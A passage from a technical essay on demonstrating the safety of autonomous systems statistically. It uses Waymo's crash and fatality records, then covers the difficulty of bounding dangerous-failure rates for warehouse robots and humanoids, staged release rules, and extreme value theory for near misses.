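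Crash counts can also miss dangerous behaviour. Waymo vehicles repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, and the company issued a software recall in December 2025. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix had worked (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). Most of the reported incidents came after Waymo had fully deployed the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so none of these incidents would appear in the table above.

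### Which severities have enough data

The data are ample for crashes with injuries or airbag deployments. For serious-injury crashes, they are sufficient for the fleet as a whole but not for every city. Waymo vehicles in Atlanta had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 over that distance, but a fleet with the same crash rate as human drivers would still have none 15% of the time.

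Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to report on deaths separately. Westword, a Denver newspaper, counts three fatal collisions involving Waymo vehicles, none of which investigators blamed on the Waymo. In two of them, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports the third, in August 2026, in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Waymo.

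By then the fleet had driven about 280 million miles. Three fatal crashes in that distance give an upper bound of 2.8 per 100 million miles, well above the human figure of 1.09 deaths. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a crash between two cars counts once in the national death rate but would count against each car's fleet. Lowering the bound to 1.09 would take 711 million miles in total without a fourth fatal crash.

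Leaving out the three crashes because the Waymo vehicles were not to blame would make the comparison unfair, since the human figure includes deaths regardless of blame. Without those crashes, the fleet would have no deaths in 280 million miles and a bound of 1.07 per 100 million, which would just pass Kalra and Paddock's first test. To exclude them fairly, an assessor would need a human rate for deaths that the driver caused.

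Waymo also offers evidence from simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, subject to the usual reservations about simulators.

These results are consistent with the RAND study. Kalra and Paddock expected that a few million miles without an injury or crash could show that the rates of those events were acceptable. Waymo benefited from an improvement much larger than 20% and a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles. It also collected most of its evidence while carrying the public, whereas the study was about proving safety before release.

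### What robots lack

The same argument for a robot fleet would need five things that driverless taxis have at least in part.

| Requirement | Driverless taxis | Warehouse arms and humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| A human baseline | Crash and mileage records for the same areas | Injury rates for whole industries, not for one task |
| A common unit of exposure | Miles | Hours, picks or totes, with people nearby for a varying share |
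| Incident reporting | Operators must report crashes, but not miles | Mainly injuries, through employers and insurers |
| Similar conditions | Public roads, with adjustments for each area | Different goods, layouts and working habits at each site |
| Stable software | Many releases counted together | Frequent retraining |

The human baseline may be the hardest to supply. Injury statistics don't show how often a human packer drops a tin on a colleague's foot per million picks. The warehouse injury rate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour covers all injuries, from forklift accidents to back strain. A company can use it to set a tolerable risk, but not to show that the arm is safer than the packer it replaced.

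Incident reporting works far better for automated vehicles than for robot arms. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle struck a child near an elementary school, and the company told NHTSA the same day. The agency opened an investigation within five days. The NTSB, the independent US accident investigator, is conducting its own investigation. If a robot arm knocks a packer's hand without causing an injury, the incident may be recorded only in the company's logs, or perhaps not at all.

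Conditions vary even on public roads. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Adjusting for this difference requires detailed local records of both crashes and traffic. People can easily reach into the bins more than three times as often in one warehouse as in another, and only the companies could supply the records needed to adjust for that.

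Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software releases and notes that recent miles make up most of the total. The pooled data can be used to estimate the fleet's overall effect, but a bound for the current release needs the adjustments described earlier for retrained policies.

### Hours without incidents, and incidents without hours

Operators often publish either a count of failures or a measure of exposure, but not both. For driverless taxis, the mileage is usually missing. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving vehicles from Cruise, 10 from Zoox and 10 from other companies, but could not calculate a crash rate for any of these companies.

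Makers of humanoid robots tend to announce how much work their robots have done. In November 2025, Figure reported that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant and loaded over 90,000 parts. The same month, Agility Robotics announced that its Digit robot had moved more than 100,000 totes in commercial use. Without a count of dangerous failures, these production figures give no bound on the failure rate. If there had been none, 1,250 hours would support an upper bound of 2.4 × 10⁻³ per hour, or one dangerous failure every 17 days of continuous running. Both fleets will have grown since, but a bound of 10⁻⁷ per hour would take 24,000 times Figure's 1,250 hours, also with no dangerous failures.

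Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside safety cages within 18 months. He cites Erikk Cass of iMerit, a data company, who puts humanoids about a decade behind automated vehicles in systems for collecting and learning from failures. iMerit has an interest in selling such systems, but the gap in published records is consistent with his view.

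### A fleet of 500 robots

Suppose a company runs 500 robots for 16 hours a day on 300 days a year. The fleet accumulates 2.4 million hours a year, and one year without a dangerous failure gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/2,400,000, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is slightly above the lower end of the SIL 1 band. The fleet would need twelve and a half years without a dangerous failure to demonstrate 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the company retrains the policy every three months and treats each version separately, no version gets more than 600,000 hours, and the best possible bound is 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

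Showing that a fleet meets a target rate λ takes 3/λ hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet that only just meets the target, with a true rate of exactly λ, would have three dangerous failures on average in that time, whatever the value of λ. In a test with dummies these failures only cost money, but in service they could injure people standing next to the robots.

A worse policy would cause much more harm before anyone had measured its dangerous-failure rate. At 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, the fleet would have 24 in its first year. If two in five caused an injury requiring days off work, as assumed earlier, about ten people would be hurt.

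It takes less time in service to show that a dangerous-failure rate is above a given limit than to show that it is below. Two dangerous failures in the first year are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is above 10⁻⁷, but a first year with none is not enough to show that it is below 10⁻⁷.

### Staged release

A company can limit the harm by starting with a few robots and adding more as the evidence grows. Waymo did this city by city, opening to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

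One possible rule limits the hours in each stage according to the failure-rate bound from all previous stages. If the next stage has as many hours as all previous stages combined, even a policy whose failure rate equals that bound would average only three dangerous failures during the stage. Total exposure can therefore double at each stage. The table applies this rule to the 500 robots, with three-month stages.

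| Stage | Robots | Hours in the stage | Total hours | Upper bound if all clean, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 25 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 50 | 60,000 | 120,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 100 | 120,000 | 240,000 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 200 | 240,000 | 480,000 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 400 | 480,000 | 960,000 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 | 500 | 600,000 | 1.56 million | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

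The whole fleet is in service after 18 months. Whether three dangerous failures per stage are acceptable depends on the kind of failure. For strikes, the company can count every motion that would have hit someone if the protective stop had not worked. If the stop fails once in 1,000 demands, three such motions correspond to an expected 0.003 actual strikes, so the company can learn about the policy with little risk of injuring anyone.

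Nothing similar protects people from hazardous handovers. If the company accepts an expected 0.1 hazardous handovers per stage, calculated at the upper bound on their rate, each stage can increase total exposure by only one-thirtieth. Growing from 30,000 hours to 2.4 million would then take more than 130 stages. For this kind of failure, the company needs either a physical precaution, such as keeping knives out of the bins, or strong evidence gathered before release.

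In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini calculates how prior evidence speeds up the process, which he calls bootstrapping confidence. If an assessor starts out 90% confident that the mishap rate is negligible, then after any period without a mishap, the chance of completing five times as much further operation without one is at least about 94%. One vehicle-year justifies five more, and those six justify another thirty. Three such steps would take the robots from 30,000 hours to over 6 million. With a uniform prior, the chance of completing the first step without a mishap would be one in six.

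Strigini's method estimates how likely a mishap is in the next period, rather than over the whole life of the fleet. That suits the decision a company faces, which is whether to deploy the next hundred robots. The method assumes that neither the robots nor their surroundings change, but Strigini acknowledges that manufacturers keep updating their systems.

### Stopping rules

The company should decide before the first stage what will halt the expansion. If one dangerous failure occurs during stage 4, the upper bound after 240,000 robot-hours is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour instead of 1.25 × 10⁻⁵. The company could hold the fleet at 100 robots until the bound reaches the planned value, which takes about 139,000 more robot-hours without another failure, or three and a half months.

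If the company ends the release at the first dangerous failure, the bounds in the table are valid even though it checks them at every stage. A bound can be wrong only if the policy runs without a dangerous failure for long enough that the bound falls below the policy's true rate, and the chance of that is at most 5%. A company that continues the release after a dangerous failure needs the sequential score described earlier.

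After a software fix, the expansion should resume only once tests show that the fix works, both in the scenes that caused the failure and in others that retraining might have affected. The school bus incidents that continued after Waymo's recall are a good reason to require these tests.

### Who bears the risk

The company gains most from a fast release, but the packers working beside the robots get hurt if its estimate is wrong. A staged release exposes fewer people, but they are still packers. Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability. Strigini points out that the vendor still risks being badly wrong and having to recall or ground its fleet. Shared liability and the risk of a recall or grounding both give the company a reason to be careful.

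There is also an argument for releasing automated vehicles early. Strigini cites a second RAND study, by Kalra and Groves, which estimated that introducing vehicles soon that are 10% safer than human drivers would save more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are 90% safer. He adds that the public may dislike the transfer of risk. A warehouse could make a similar case if the arm spares packers from lifting injuries, but it would have to show how many injuries the arm prevents. The packers who avoid those injuries may also not be the ones put at risk by standing next to the arm.

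Early stages could take place where few people work, but the company would then learn less about strikes. If nobody comes within reach during the first 30,000 hours, those hours provide evidence only about drops. Dummies, or volunteers protected by the stop and a low speed limit, give better evidence for the same amount of risk.

### Counting near misses

Near misses are far more common than injuries, so a fleet can record many of them in a short time. The simplest way to estimate injuries from near misses is to assume a fixed ratio between the two. If there is one injury for every 1,000 near misses, the expected number of injuries for 500 near misses is 0.5.

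Waymo's figures show the risk of borrowing such a ratio from elsewhere. Among human drivers in its benchmark, about 5.7% of injury crashes are serious. Applying that share to Waymo's 183 injury crashes gives about 10 serious ones, but there were 3. The borrowed ratio overestimated the harm in this case, but one could easily underestimate the harm from a strong robot arm with a good record of avoiding light contacts.

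### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory estimates the ratio from the robot's own data. Instead of classifying each event as a near miss or not, the assessor measures something continuous in every trial, such as the peak contact force or the smallest distance to a hand. For a very wide range of distributions, the values above a high threshold u approximately follow one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution:

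P(X > u + y) = P(X > u) × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the excess over the threshold, and ξ describes the tail. If ξ is zero, the last factor becomes e^(−y/σ). A positive ξ means extreme values are more common than in this exponential case, and a negative ξ means the excess has a maximum.

Suppose the arm makes 100,000 picks with an instrumented dummy hand in reach, and the limit for a strike is 150 newtons. No contact exceeds this limit, but 100 contacts exceed 50 newtons, by 20 newtons on average. With only 100 such contacts, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so values from −0.2 to 0.2 are plausible. The last column assumes that people are within reach during a tenth of picks.

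| ξ | Strikes per pick with a hand in reach | Strikes per pick in use |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.2 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

The strike target is 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ per pick, so the arm might meet it easily, only just, or not at all. Counting only the strikes in the same 100,000 picks gives an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶. The contact forces give a useful best estimate, but the upper end of their range is lower than this bound by less than a factor of two.

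Road safety researchers have used the method for two decades. In *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (2006), Songchitruksa and Tarko applied it to right-angle collisions at 12 intersections with traffic lights. They measured the time between one vehicle leaving the point where two paths cross and the next vehicle reaching it. A time of zero means a collision. At seven of the 12 intersections, the predicted number of crashes fell within the confidence interval from past crash records. The estimates were imprecise because the observation periods were short. The paper's simulations suggested that three to six weeks of observation would give estimates about as precise as those from four years of crash counts.

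That is a large saving, but those intersections had crash records against which the researchers could check the predictions. A new robot policy has no such record, and several things can make the extrapolation fail without any sign in the data:

- **A different cause.** Ordinary contacts contain no information about strikes from sudden faults, such as the frozen camera image mentioned earlier.
- **The wrong measurement.** A vehicle that passes a stopped school bus may be many metres from the nearest child. A record of distances would class this as safe driving.
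- **An active protective stop.** If the stop halts the arm 10 cm from a hand, the distances pile up at 10 cm, and a curve fitted to them describes the stop instead of the policy. The assessor therefore needs to switch the stop off here too.
- **Clustered events.** Thirty hard contacts from one badly placed shelf are closer to one observation than to thirty.
- **No gradual warning.** Unless engineers can measure how close a grip is to failing, drops have no near misses to extrapolate from.

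The same contact force can bruise one person's hand and break another's, so even a perfect estimate of force would not be enough to estimate injuries. The assessor would need separate data on how injury depends on force. Without those data, the assessor could report only the rate of contacts above the ISO limit.

The assessor can test the fitted curve over a short range. With ξ at zero, about 8 of the 100 contacts above 50 newtons should exceed 100 newtons. If 20 do, the tail is heavier than assumed, and the estimate for 150 newtons is too low. If 8 do, the curve is right up to 100 newtons, but extending it from there to 150 newtons still relies on an assumption.
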